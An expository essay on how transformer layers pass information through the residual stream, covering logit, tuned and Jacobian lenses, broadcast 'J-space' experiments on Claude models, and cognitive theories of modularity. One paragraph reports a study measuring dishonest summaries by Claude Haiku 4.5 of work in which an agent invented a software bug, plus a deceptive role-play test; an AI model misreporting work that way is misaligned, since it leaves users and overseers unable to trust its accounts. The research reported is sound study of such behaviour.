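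In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on an example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens does. They attribute such failures to features being represented differently from layer to layer. Information about the output is therefore present early, but in a format the unembedding can't decode.

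This doesn't show that any component in the model performs the same translation. The tuned lens also learns to predict the final answer, so it might translate a vector for Lennon straight into "Ono". According to Barez and colleagues, it skips intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does. This makes it a poor tool for finding a bridge entity.

Normalisation shrinks a result as the rest of the stream grows. Suppose a layer writes a result of length 5 into a stream of 768 dimensions. If the whole stream has length 20, a neuron that reads exactly along the result's direction receives about 6.9 after normalisation. If later layers bring the stream to length 100, the neuron receives only 1.4, which may be below its threshold. The same growth can weaken attention. If it reduces a matching key's score from 4 to 0.8, while a mismatched key scores 0, the weight on the match falls from 0.98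 to 0.69.

A component in a late layer can learn larger weights to make up for shrinkage, so shrinkage matters most when a result reaches a component that wasn't trained to read it. Shrinkage may also limit back-patching. Normalisation lets an early layer read a long vector from a late one, but the early layer's output is small compared with that vector.

**Erasure.** A later component can also write the negative of a result, as the candidate erasing heads and neurons in the first sections appear to do, or add something unrelated along the same direction. This harms only components that read the result afterwards, and it may be useful if it frees space for other results. The logit lens gives weak evidence of erasure, because probabilities sum to one and a token's probability can fall just because another's rises. In the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, for example, the probability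 of the second relation's token falls after layer 5 while the answer's rises.

### A common format in the middle layers

Formats cannot change completely at every layer, or moving vectors between layers would hardly ever work. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) points out that the logit lens is an extreme case of skipping layers, since it sets the writes of all the remaining layers to zero. Removing a single middle layer from a trained transformer, or swapping two neighbouring ones, is less drastic and usually leaves most of its predictions intact, but removing the first layer is often disastrous.

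This suggests that the middle layers share a format to some extent. However, each layer adds only a small part of the stream, so when one is missing, later layers still receive most of their usual input. Swapping neighbouring layers tests only whether the format changes slowly, so layers far apart could still be incompatible.

Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes results show that layers partly share a format. In LLaMA 2 13B, they could often decode the bridge from early-layer vectors. With late-layer vectors at "Imagine", they could do so almost only by inserting the vector after the final layer, where only the unembedding reads it. Late vectors may therefore be in a format suited to the output.

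Repeated back-patching supports the same conclusion. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applied back-patching up to ten times in a row to the image tokens of models that process both images and text. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, and kept falling with each further round. The paper attributes this to the vectors becoming less and less like anything the earlier layers were trained to read.

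### Writes that have done their job

Sometimes later components don't read a result because every component that needs it has already read it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to sort numbers. Depending on the random starting weights, some models learned to sort with the first head alone, while others needed both.

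At the end of such a model, the stream is a sum of five terms,

$$e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the writes of the heads, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are those of the MLP layers. In the 17 models that needed both heads, Gatmiry and colleagues deleted $a_1$ from the stream just after the first MLP layer had read it. At least 98.5% of each model's predictions stayed the same. Deleting $a_1$ before that point would have been very different, since no model could sort without its first head.

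They then left $m_1$ in place for the second layer and subtracted it only before the final readout. In 12 models, at least 91% of predictions stayed the same. In the other five, only 2–47% did, so their readout still depended directly on $m_1$. All 17 models had the same architecture and task, but they differed in how long a write remained useful.

Ablating the same write can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on when the experimenter removes it. A probe can also find a result in the stream long after any component last used it. These models are tiny, and large language models may have many more late components reading each write.

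### Changing the medium

Several recent designs change the residual stream. Hyper-connections, used in DeepSeek-V4, replace it with parallel streams that mix at every layer. A model could keep a result in one stream while later layers write mostly to another, which would protect the result from being overwritten or diluted.

The mixing can itself cause trouble, because its effects multiply with depth. If every layer amplified a signal by 5%, the signal would be 19 times as large after 60 layers, and if every layer weakened it by 5%, only about 5% would remain. *mHC* (2025) introduced the constraint that DeepSeek-V4 places on its mixing matrices. Products of such matrices also meet the constraint, so the mixing can't amplify a signal at any depth. The matrices also have no negative weights, so the mixing can't cancel a write by subtracting one copy of it from another, although a layer can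 still cancel it by writing its negative.

The constraint does not keep the streams separate. Suppose there are two streams, and each layer keeps 90% of each stream's content in place and moves 10% to the other. A result written to one stream is split 63 to 37 between the two after six layers and almost evenly after 30. To keep a result in one stream for longer, the model has to learn to mix them less.

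*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a modified version with four streams and mixing that depends on the token. Other successors add more streams or replace the constraint. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives. Most of the measured benefits are general ones, which do not show whether later layers can read an early result more easily. *xHC* (2026) credits hyper-connections with significant improvements in pretraining for a modest amount of extra computation, and *Ablate and Rescue* cites gains in training stability and benchmark scores.

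These designs also carry information only upwards. So do Attention Residuals, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. They could help with shrinkage and erasure, but they cannot bring a bridge entity found at layer 20 back to a fact stored at layer 5. Doing that requires a way to return results to lower layers. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yu and colleagues in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved multi-hop answers.

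Looped models run the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their eight-layer model the same weights as the bottom four, so layer 5 was layer 1 run again. The cosine similarity between the bridge's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1 was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. The table shows the looped models' accuracy on two-hop questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop training example.

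| Looped model and data | First fact seen in two-hop training | First fact not seen in two-hop training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata text | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata text | 74% | 62% |

The ordinary GPT-style model stayed near chance on both kinds of question with invented facts. Looping makes the stored facts available again after the first hop and also pushes the model to write the bridge in a format that layer 1 can read. Because looping makes both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

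## A format that many components can read

Training does not push an ordinary transformer, as it does a looped model, to write its results in a format that its first layer can read, and two of its components can end up sharing a code that no others use. The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small come close to this. The sign of their signal indicates only a position, so a component that needed the name could not get it from the sign. Such a signal is private because only a few components can use it, whereas many later components can read a broadcast format and use it for different purposes.

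Suppose a model can identify a country from ten kinds of clue and answer twenty kinds of question about it, with one component for each. If each clue component used a different private code with each question component, the model would need 200 codes. With a shared format, the 30 components only have to learn one, and the model can use a clue to answer a question even if the two never appeared together in training. The drawback is that every component that reads the format also receives whatever else the model writes in it. Private signals therefore seem more likely between components that always work together, and a shared format seems more likely for results that the model may need for almost anything.

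To test whether many components use a format, researchers can change one signal in the same way while the network answers many different questions, and see whether each answer changes to match. This is a better test than examining the weights, which cannot show shared use on their own.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026) looked for a broadcast format in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with representations of concepts that a model could put into words if the text called for it, then tested whether the model also used the same representations for other purposes.

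To find these representations, they measured how a small change in the stream affects the model's later output. Adding a tiny vector $\varepsilon u$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final stream at the same or any later token $t'$ by about $\varepsilon K u$, where $K = \partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. Multiplying this change by the unembedding gives the effect on every token's logit.

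$K$ depends on the text, since the same change can have different effects in different contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

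The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns a stream vector into a ranked list of the tokens that the vector would, on average, lead the model to produce now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix $J_\ell$ is the identity.

Each token $q$ also has a direction, the J-lens vector $v_q = J_\ell^\top w_q$, where $w_q$ is the token's row of the unembedding. If we ignore the final normalisation, the dot product of $v_q$ with a unit vector $u$ is the average effect that adding $u$ has on the token's logit. Suppose that adding one unit along direction A raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in half of all texts and by 1 in the other half. The vector for "spider" then has a component of 1.5 along A. If adding one unit along direction B raises the logit by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the component along B is zero, even though B changes the logit more than A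 does in every text.

In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, computed the coordinates $c = V^{+} h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse), and swapped them:

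$$h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If the coordinates are 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 for "spider" and 4 for "ant" and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8".

The tuned lens is less useful here because it tends to skip intermediate steps. On multi-hop questions, deleting the J-lens direction for an intermediate step disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it was not built for that.

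### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the entire stream. If the J-space included every combination of these vectors, it would include every possible signal. It therefore includes only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

When three arrows lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the combinations that use only one arrow form three rays, but combinations of up to two cover the whole plane. The limit on how many vectors a combination may use therefore matters, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues admit that their choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, combinations of 25 vectors still leave most of the space uncovered. The J-space component of a stream vector is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the stream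 vector minus that component.

### One swap, many questions

The most direct test of broadcasting used prompts that required different facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, as expected if all the later components read the same signal.

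The vector for "China" is the direction that makes the model more likely to output "China", but the model output "Beijing" when the question was about a capital. This result is hard to explain if the vector simply pushes the model towards a word. Later components must have used the same vector to look up different information for each question.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. That gives twelve possible swaps per question and 192 in all. The right new answer came first in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The categories differed greatly:

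- Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 swaps.
- Months and animals together succeeded in 34 of 96, with months doing better.
- Number words succeeded in none of 48 at normal strength.

The evidence for broadcasting is therefore strong for countries and patchy elsewhere. Swaps mostly failed where the stream had little similarity to the original word's J-lens vector, so there was little to swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from the vectors for number words. Other models represent numbers as circles and helices, which makes the second explanation plausible, but nobody has shown that it is correct here.

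Swapping some numbers does change the model's answer. Sonnet 4.5 solves "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" by computing 21 and then 42, and both appear in the lens. Swapping 21 for 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The same vector had a different effect depending on which result it replaced. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

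### How much the J-space part matters

The lens also picks up the bridge entities of two-hop questions. Swapping the bridge entity for another of the same kind changed the answer to match on 54% of 50 such prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that later layers looked up the answer. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

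These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, since other directions might encode the bridge just as well. So Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a probe for each bridge without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the stream over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all bridges. They split each probe into its J-space component, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table shows how often each swap produced the new answer on 90 prompts.

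| What they swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space components of the probes | 61% |
| Remainders of the probes | 28% |
| Remainders, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the new bridge into the J-space. Holding the J-space fixed blocks that route and nearly eliminates the effect, but it also keeps the original bridge there, so the model receives two conflicting signals. The 6% therefore shows that the J-space component usually prevails when the two conflict, not that the remainder would have no effect without a conflict.

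The difference was even larger when the researchers asked a model to think of an item and then name it. Swapping the J-space component of a concept put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size. An effect on naming is less surprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

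### Tasks that use other signals

If the J-space carries broadcast signals, tasks with their own circuits should not need it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's vector, for example "Spanish" for "French". After this swap, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from "García Márquez" to "Victor Hugo", and its answer for the country's currency before the euro changed from "peseta" to "franc". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the Spanish.

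The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a signal can be present in the broadcast format while a task relies on something else. But the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so a head that continues the text could still read the language from the unchanged passage. That would also bypass the swapped signal, but it would leave open whether the information in the passage lies outside the J-space.

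Line lengths give a clearer contrast. Like Haiku 3.5 with its counting curve, Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width. The lens showed practically no numbers while it did so, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters were in a line. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, and changed the answer from F to S when they asked for the number's first letter. The same swap did not move the line break, but this is partly to be expected, because the lens showed hardly any numbers to swap during that task. The more important result is that the model broke the lines correctly without them.

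The model seems to keep the count in a private format and copy it into the broadcast format when a question requires it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the copying mechanism.

They also deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except directions for tokens that the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read each result back as text instead of carrying it in the stream.

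The same word's vector can also serve different purposes at different depths. In one experiment, the model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France. One task was to name that country, and the other was to name a different one. Deleting the "France" vector in the early part of the middle layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Deleting the vector in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. The early vector seems to supply later components with the word to avoid, while the late one promotes the word.

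### Layers, capacity and amplification

The J-space has meaningful content from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. In earlier layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in later ones it mainly shows the next token. The early layers may hold no such content, or the lens may be unable to read it.

An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens supports the lower boundary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something changes at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that this change is the start of broadcasting.

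Within the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token, meaning that they improve the reconstruction of the stream more than random directions would. They explain less than 10% of its variance. Several vectors can represent one concept, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few, including those it had not read yet, apparently because the vectors together represented "animal".

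To test whether the weights amplify J-space signals more than others, the researchers fed single directions of length one into the next MLP layer and divided the length of its output by the median for random directions. This ratio, the gain, rose to about ten in the middle layers for J-lens vectors but stayed near one for the directions in which neurons of the previous layer write. The gain is only a rough guide to what happens on a text, because a real stream contains many other writes.

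The bias towards J-lens vectors is smaller in individual neurons. The researchers compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neighbouring neurons' directions. The best match was a J-lens vector for 60–65% of neurons in the middle layers and about 15% in earlier layers, compared with 50% expected by chance.

An attention head that relays a J-space signal has to preserve the signal's strength and identity. For example, after passing through the head's OV circuit, the vector for "lightning" should still be long and should still resemble the original more than it resembles the vectors for other words. The researchers ranked the heads in the middle layers on both criteria and called the top 1% broadcast heads.

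The researchers then added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the user's message, told the model that someone might have planted a thought, and asked what it noticed. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when they ablated the broadcast heads. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, ablating the broadcast heads changed the most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop.

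J-lens vectors align more with the value and output weights of attention heads than with their query and key weights. They more often serve as payloads, the content a head moves, than as addresses, which determine where it attends.

### Is the evidence circular?

J-lens vectors are directions with a large average effect on what the model says. For a direction to have such an effect, later layers usually have to pass it on or amplify it. Finding that later layers amplify J-lens vectors may therefore mostly reflect how the researchers chose them.

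A small step $\varepsilon u$ changes the logit of token $q$ by $\varepsilon\, v_q^\top u$ on average, so among steps of equal length, a step along $v_q$ raises the logit most. Suppose the next MLP layer reads only the first of two coordinates and adds nine times its value back to it, and the unembedding then reads both equally, with $w_q = (1, 1)$. The J-lens vector is then $(10, 1)$, which lies almost entirely along the amplified coordinate. This vector would have a high gain even if only one component used it.

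Neither the comparison with random directions nor a stricter control for attention heads answers this objection. In the stricter control, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues rotated all the J-lens vectors together at random, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. No head relayed the rotated vectors nearly as well as the originals. But the rotation also destroys the vectors' relation to the output, so the control only rules out their lengths and angles as the explanation.

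Sparse autoencoder features are a better comparison, because training selects them for reconstructing the stream, not for their effect on later layers. The features whose lens readout was concentrated on a few tokens had the highest gain, which exceeded even that of the J-lens vectors at the start of the middle layers. But these features were sorted with the lens, so the comparison is not fully independent. A stricter test would use directions that affect later layers just as strongly without promoting particular words, and none of these comparisons does that.

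The objection applies less to the behavioural evidence. The definition of the "China" vector does not require it to yield "Beijing" for one question and "Asia" for another. Strong amplification alone would not explain why the "French" vector changes an answer about authors while the continuation of a text stays in Spanish. The objection partly applies to the ablation of broadcast heads. The researchers chose these heads because they relay J-lens vectors, then tested whether the model could report a J-lens vector, so a drop was likely. However, the size of the drop and the small effect of the ablation on ordinary text were not guaranteed.

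They also predicted that if a model reasons with signals for things it could say, teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. In a separate test, which never asked for a reflection, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. After the training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, the deletion reversed only part of the improvement.

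### What the lens selects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. They write $K(c,\tau)$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ from one token to the token $\tau$ places later, and $G_c$ for its average over $\tau$. For a unit direction $v$, the size of the lens's response is exactly

$$\lVert J v\rVert = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)\,v\rVert}_{a}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)\,v\rVert}}_{\rho_\tau}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}}_{\rho_c}.$$

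The equation holds because the denominators cancel. The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if the effect is the same in every text. In the following example, each direction affects a single output number at two later tokens in each of two texts.

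| Effect in text 1 | Effect in text 2 | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Lens response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 2 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two directions have the largest effects, but the lens misses them completely. (In the last row, $\rho_c$ is set to zero by convention because its denominator is zero.) Each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of the directions with a strong response, weighted by how well their effects match that token's row of the unembedding.

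This partly supports the circularity objection, since the lens favours large effects by design. It also favours signals that later layers treat in the same way across texts. We would expect a broadcast format to have this consistency, but a direction that only the unembedding reads can have it too, and the lens would also select that direction. Experiments such as the country swaps are therefore needed to show whether many components use a signal.

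The theory also bears on what lies outside the J-space, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found includes most sparse autoencoder features. These features mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range. The effects of such features can change from token to token, so averaging over later tokens would tend to remove those effects even if many components read the features. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that give more weight to rapidly changing effects. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues got fairly similar results when they varied which later tokens they included, but they compared how well the lens revealed intermediate steps, not syntax.

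Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the lens selects can account for almost none of the stream's variance or almost all of it, so the small share needs no special explanation. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 0.05 and a perfectly consistent effect, and another has a variance of 1 and an effect that averages to zero. The lens selects only the first, which accounts for less than 5% of the total variance.

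Tests of the theory used small two-layer transformers trained on sequences that depended on three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence, as predicted. When they differed in how fast they rotated through eight states, the order was right in every run for the first layer and in all but one for the second. These models are far simpler than Claude. The equation for the lens's response holds for any model, but the tests don't show which signals in a large model have these properties.

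### Longer concepts and other models

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Some swaps may therefore have failed because the lens has no vector for the whole concept, rather than because there is no shared signal.

To get around this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that stop just before it, averaged the stream at the last token, subtracted the average for all the other words and corrected for the directions in which the stream varies most. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names did not. The template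 lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early, because it too is fitted to what the model is about to output.

Both lenses also produce an unordered list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list does not show which belongs with which, so it would not reveal binding IDs.

The evidence from other models so far concerns the vectors more than the broadcasting. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer. The vectors also predicted how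 the probabilities of all the other words would shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled.

This confirms that the averaged Jacobian gives a usable direction for a word in models outside Anthropic. But it tests steering towards that word, and a signal that reaches only the output could pass the test. To test broadcasting, one could repeat the swap of "France" for "China" in these models and check whether their answers about the capital, language and continent all change.

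## How theories of mind connect specialised modules

Theories of the human mind also differ over whether specialised parts exchange private signals or use a shared format. Many cognitive scientists think the mind contains modules, specialised systems for tasks such as seeing, understanding speech or recognising faces. They disagree about which systems can pass on results, what format the results take, which systems can read them, and what limits the exchange.

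Suppose a friend asks you on a Sunday afternoon, "Is the bank open?" To answer "No", you have to recognise the words, take "bank" to mean a place with money rather than the side of a river, remember what day it is, and know that banks close on Sundays. This takes hearing, language, memory and speech.

### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, while reasoning and deciding do not. He treated modularity as a matter of degree. Roughly, a module handles one domain, is innate, has its own brain circuits, is not built from simpler processes and does not share resources such as memory with other systems. He thought the most important property might be informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind, even if it would help.

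The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two lines have the same length, but the one that ends in arrow tails looks longer than the one that ends in arrowheads. It still looks longer after you have measured both, so the visual system does not seem to use what you know about their lengths.

Little information leaves a module either. Other systems receive its final result but hardly any of the steps that led to it. For example, people who have just read the time from a watch often can't say what its numerals look like. The results are also shallow. Vision might deliver "dog", but not "the dog that bit my neighbour last year", because recognising that particular dog requires memories that an encapsulated visual module can't access.

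When your friend asks about the bank, the language module turns the sound into a sentence and passes on its words and grammar. It can't check the calendar. Central systems do that, and they can draw on everything you know, since almost any fact could matter. For example, this branch may open on Sundays, or your friend may be joking. Fodor also argued that how reasonable a belief is depends on how well it fits with all your other beliefs. A computation that reads only a few representations at a time can't easily assess this fit. Fodor later presented this tension between local computation and global thought as a problem for any computational theory of the mind, and Wilson's *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* discusses it.

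Fodor explained how results leave the modules, but not how the rest of the mind combines them. He admitted that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on central processes.

### Do beliefs change perception?

One objection to encapsulation is that people often perceive what they expect. Warren (1970), in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, replaced one sound in the word "legislatures" with a cough. Listeners heard the complete word and could not tell where in it the cough occurred. Fodor replied that such effects can come from knowledge stored inside a module. If the language module contains a list of words, it can use that list to fill the gap without using outside information.

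This reply would make the theory untestable if its defenders could assign any knowledge to a module once that knowledge turned out to affect perception. A fair test needs knowledge that clearly belongs outside the module, such as what a story is about. In *Lexical Access during Sentence Comprehension*, Swinney (1979) played people a sentence about a man who found "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in his room. As they listened, they decided whether letters on a screen formed a word. Right after "bugs", they recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word, although the sentence had ruled out the hidden-microphone meaning. Three syllables later, they recognised only "ant" faster. If "bank" works the same way, the language module briefly activates both the financial and the riverside meaning, and context then removes the one that doesn't fit.

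Context sometimes acts earlier. Tabossi (1988), in *Accessing Lexical Ambiguity in Different Types of Sentential Contexts*, found that a sentence can activate only the fitting meaning of an ambiguous word if it brings out a typical property of the thing meant. Word recognition therefore seems to be only partly encapsulated. Fodor's definition allows for degrees, but it predicts less with each such exception.

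Other apparent effects of the mind on perception come from how people respond to an experiment. Studies in the 1990s reported that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. Durgin and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, so that they would not guess its purpose. The backpack had no reliable effect on these participants' judgements. Participants in the earlier studies had probably guessed what the experimenters expected and adjusted their answers.

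### Many modules and the routing problem

Fodor limited modules mainly to perception and language. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes this as one end of a spectrum. At the other end is massive modularity, the view that modules also do most of our thinking, with separate ones for tasks such as detecting cheats or working out other people's intentions. Its supporters usually define "module" more broadly than Fodor did. On this broader definition, a module only has to be specialised for a function, and it may take in a good deal of information from elsewhere. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) complain that critics attack the modern view as if it still used Fodor's definition.

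If specialised modules do the thinking, something has to send each problem to the right module, as Fodor argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Suppose one module handles only promises and another only threats. Some mechanism must first decide whether "I'll be back tomorrow" is a promise or a threat. If that mechanism handles every kind of sentence, the mind has at least one general-purpose system. If it is another specialised module, some earlier mechanism must have selected its input, and the same question applies to that mechanism.

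Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, argues that a mind made of modules can be flexible and sensitive to context because the modules compete for mental resources, with more going to those likely to produce useful results for little effort. Many modules could respond to a friend's question, for example, but only a few get enough resources to finish, so no central system has to understand the question first. However, the mind still needs some way to estimate which results will be useful, and this estimate may depend on a great deal of knowledge.

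### Enzymes in a common pool

Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, proposes that mental modules work on a common pool of representations, without a router. Each module has a template, takes representations that match it, changes them and returns the results to the pool, where other modules may use them. Barrett compares the modules to enzymes, which float among thousands of kinds of molecules in a cell and act only on those that fit their binding sites.

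The bank question might go through the pool like this:

1. The language system adds the representation "question: is the bank open now?".
2. A module whose template is "question about opening times" takes it and returns it with the tag "needs day".
3. A module for dates matches the tag and adds "Sunday".
4. A module that compares days with opening times now has what it needs and adds "closed".
5. A module for speech matches an answered question and produces "No".

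Barrett suggests that a tag added by one module can switch another module on or off, or change how it treats a representation. The same sentence could therefore set off different processes in a joke and in a serious conversation. A highly specialised module can still respond to context, because other modules change the input it takes from the pool.

One objection is that matching requires many comparisons. With 1,000 modules and 100 representations in the pool, there are 100,000 possible pairs. Molecules meet their enzymes through enormous numbers of random collisions, but a brain needs some other way to make so many comparisons at once. A second objection is that a template matches the form of a representation and not its meaning. "The bank is closed" and "you can't get cash at the counter today" may call for the same response but have little in common in form. Another module could add the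 same tag to both, but it would first have to recognise that they are equivalent. The pool removes the need for a central router, but part of the routing problem remains because something still has to attach the right tags.

### The blackboard of Hearsay-II

Engineers had already built a system with a common pool, the 1970s speech-understanding program Hearsay-II, which answered spoken requests for articles about computer science. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, its specialised programs, or knowledge sources, communicated only through a shared data structure called the blackboard.

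An entry on the blackboard is a hypothesis about part of the recording. It has a level (such as syllable, word or phrase), a start and end time, and a credibility rating. Suppose one knowledge source proposes "bank" with a rating of 60 and "bang" with 65 for the same stretch of sound. A knowledge source for grammar then raises the rating of "bank", because "is the bank open" forms a question while "is the bang open" makes little sense in this domain. The word recogniser needs no grammar rules of its own to benefit from this change.

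This is the reverse of encapsulation, since a result at one level can change the choice at a lower one. It also creates a new bottleneck, because many knowledge sources could act at any moment. Hearsay-II therefore had a scheduler, which estimated the value of each possible step and ran the most promising one. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the system interpreted about 90% of its test sentences correctly. This shows that a blackboard can work, at least in a narrow domain where designers write all the knowledge sources to fit it.

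### Does a common pool need a common code?

A shared store lets modules exchange results only if each module can decode what the others write to it. Vision might represent a shape, hearing a sequence of sounds, and memory a fact. If the modules evolved or developed separately, it is not clear why they would use the same code.

Hearsay-II needed only a partly shared format. Every hypothesis listed its level, times and rating in the same way, but the content differed from level to level. A knowledge source that built words from syllables had to understand only those two levels. Barrett's templates require even less shared format, because a module needs to recognise only the part of a representation that fits its template.

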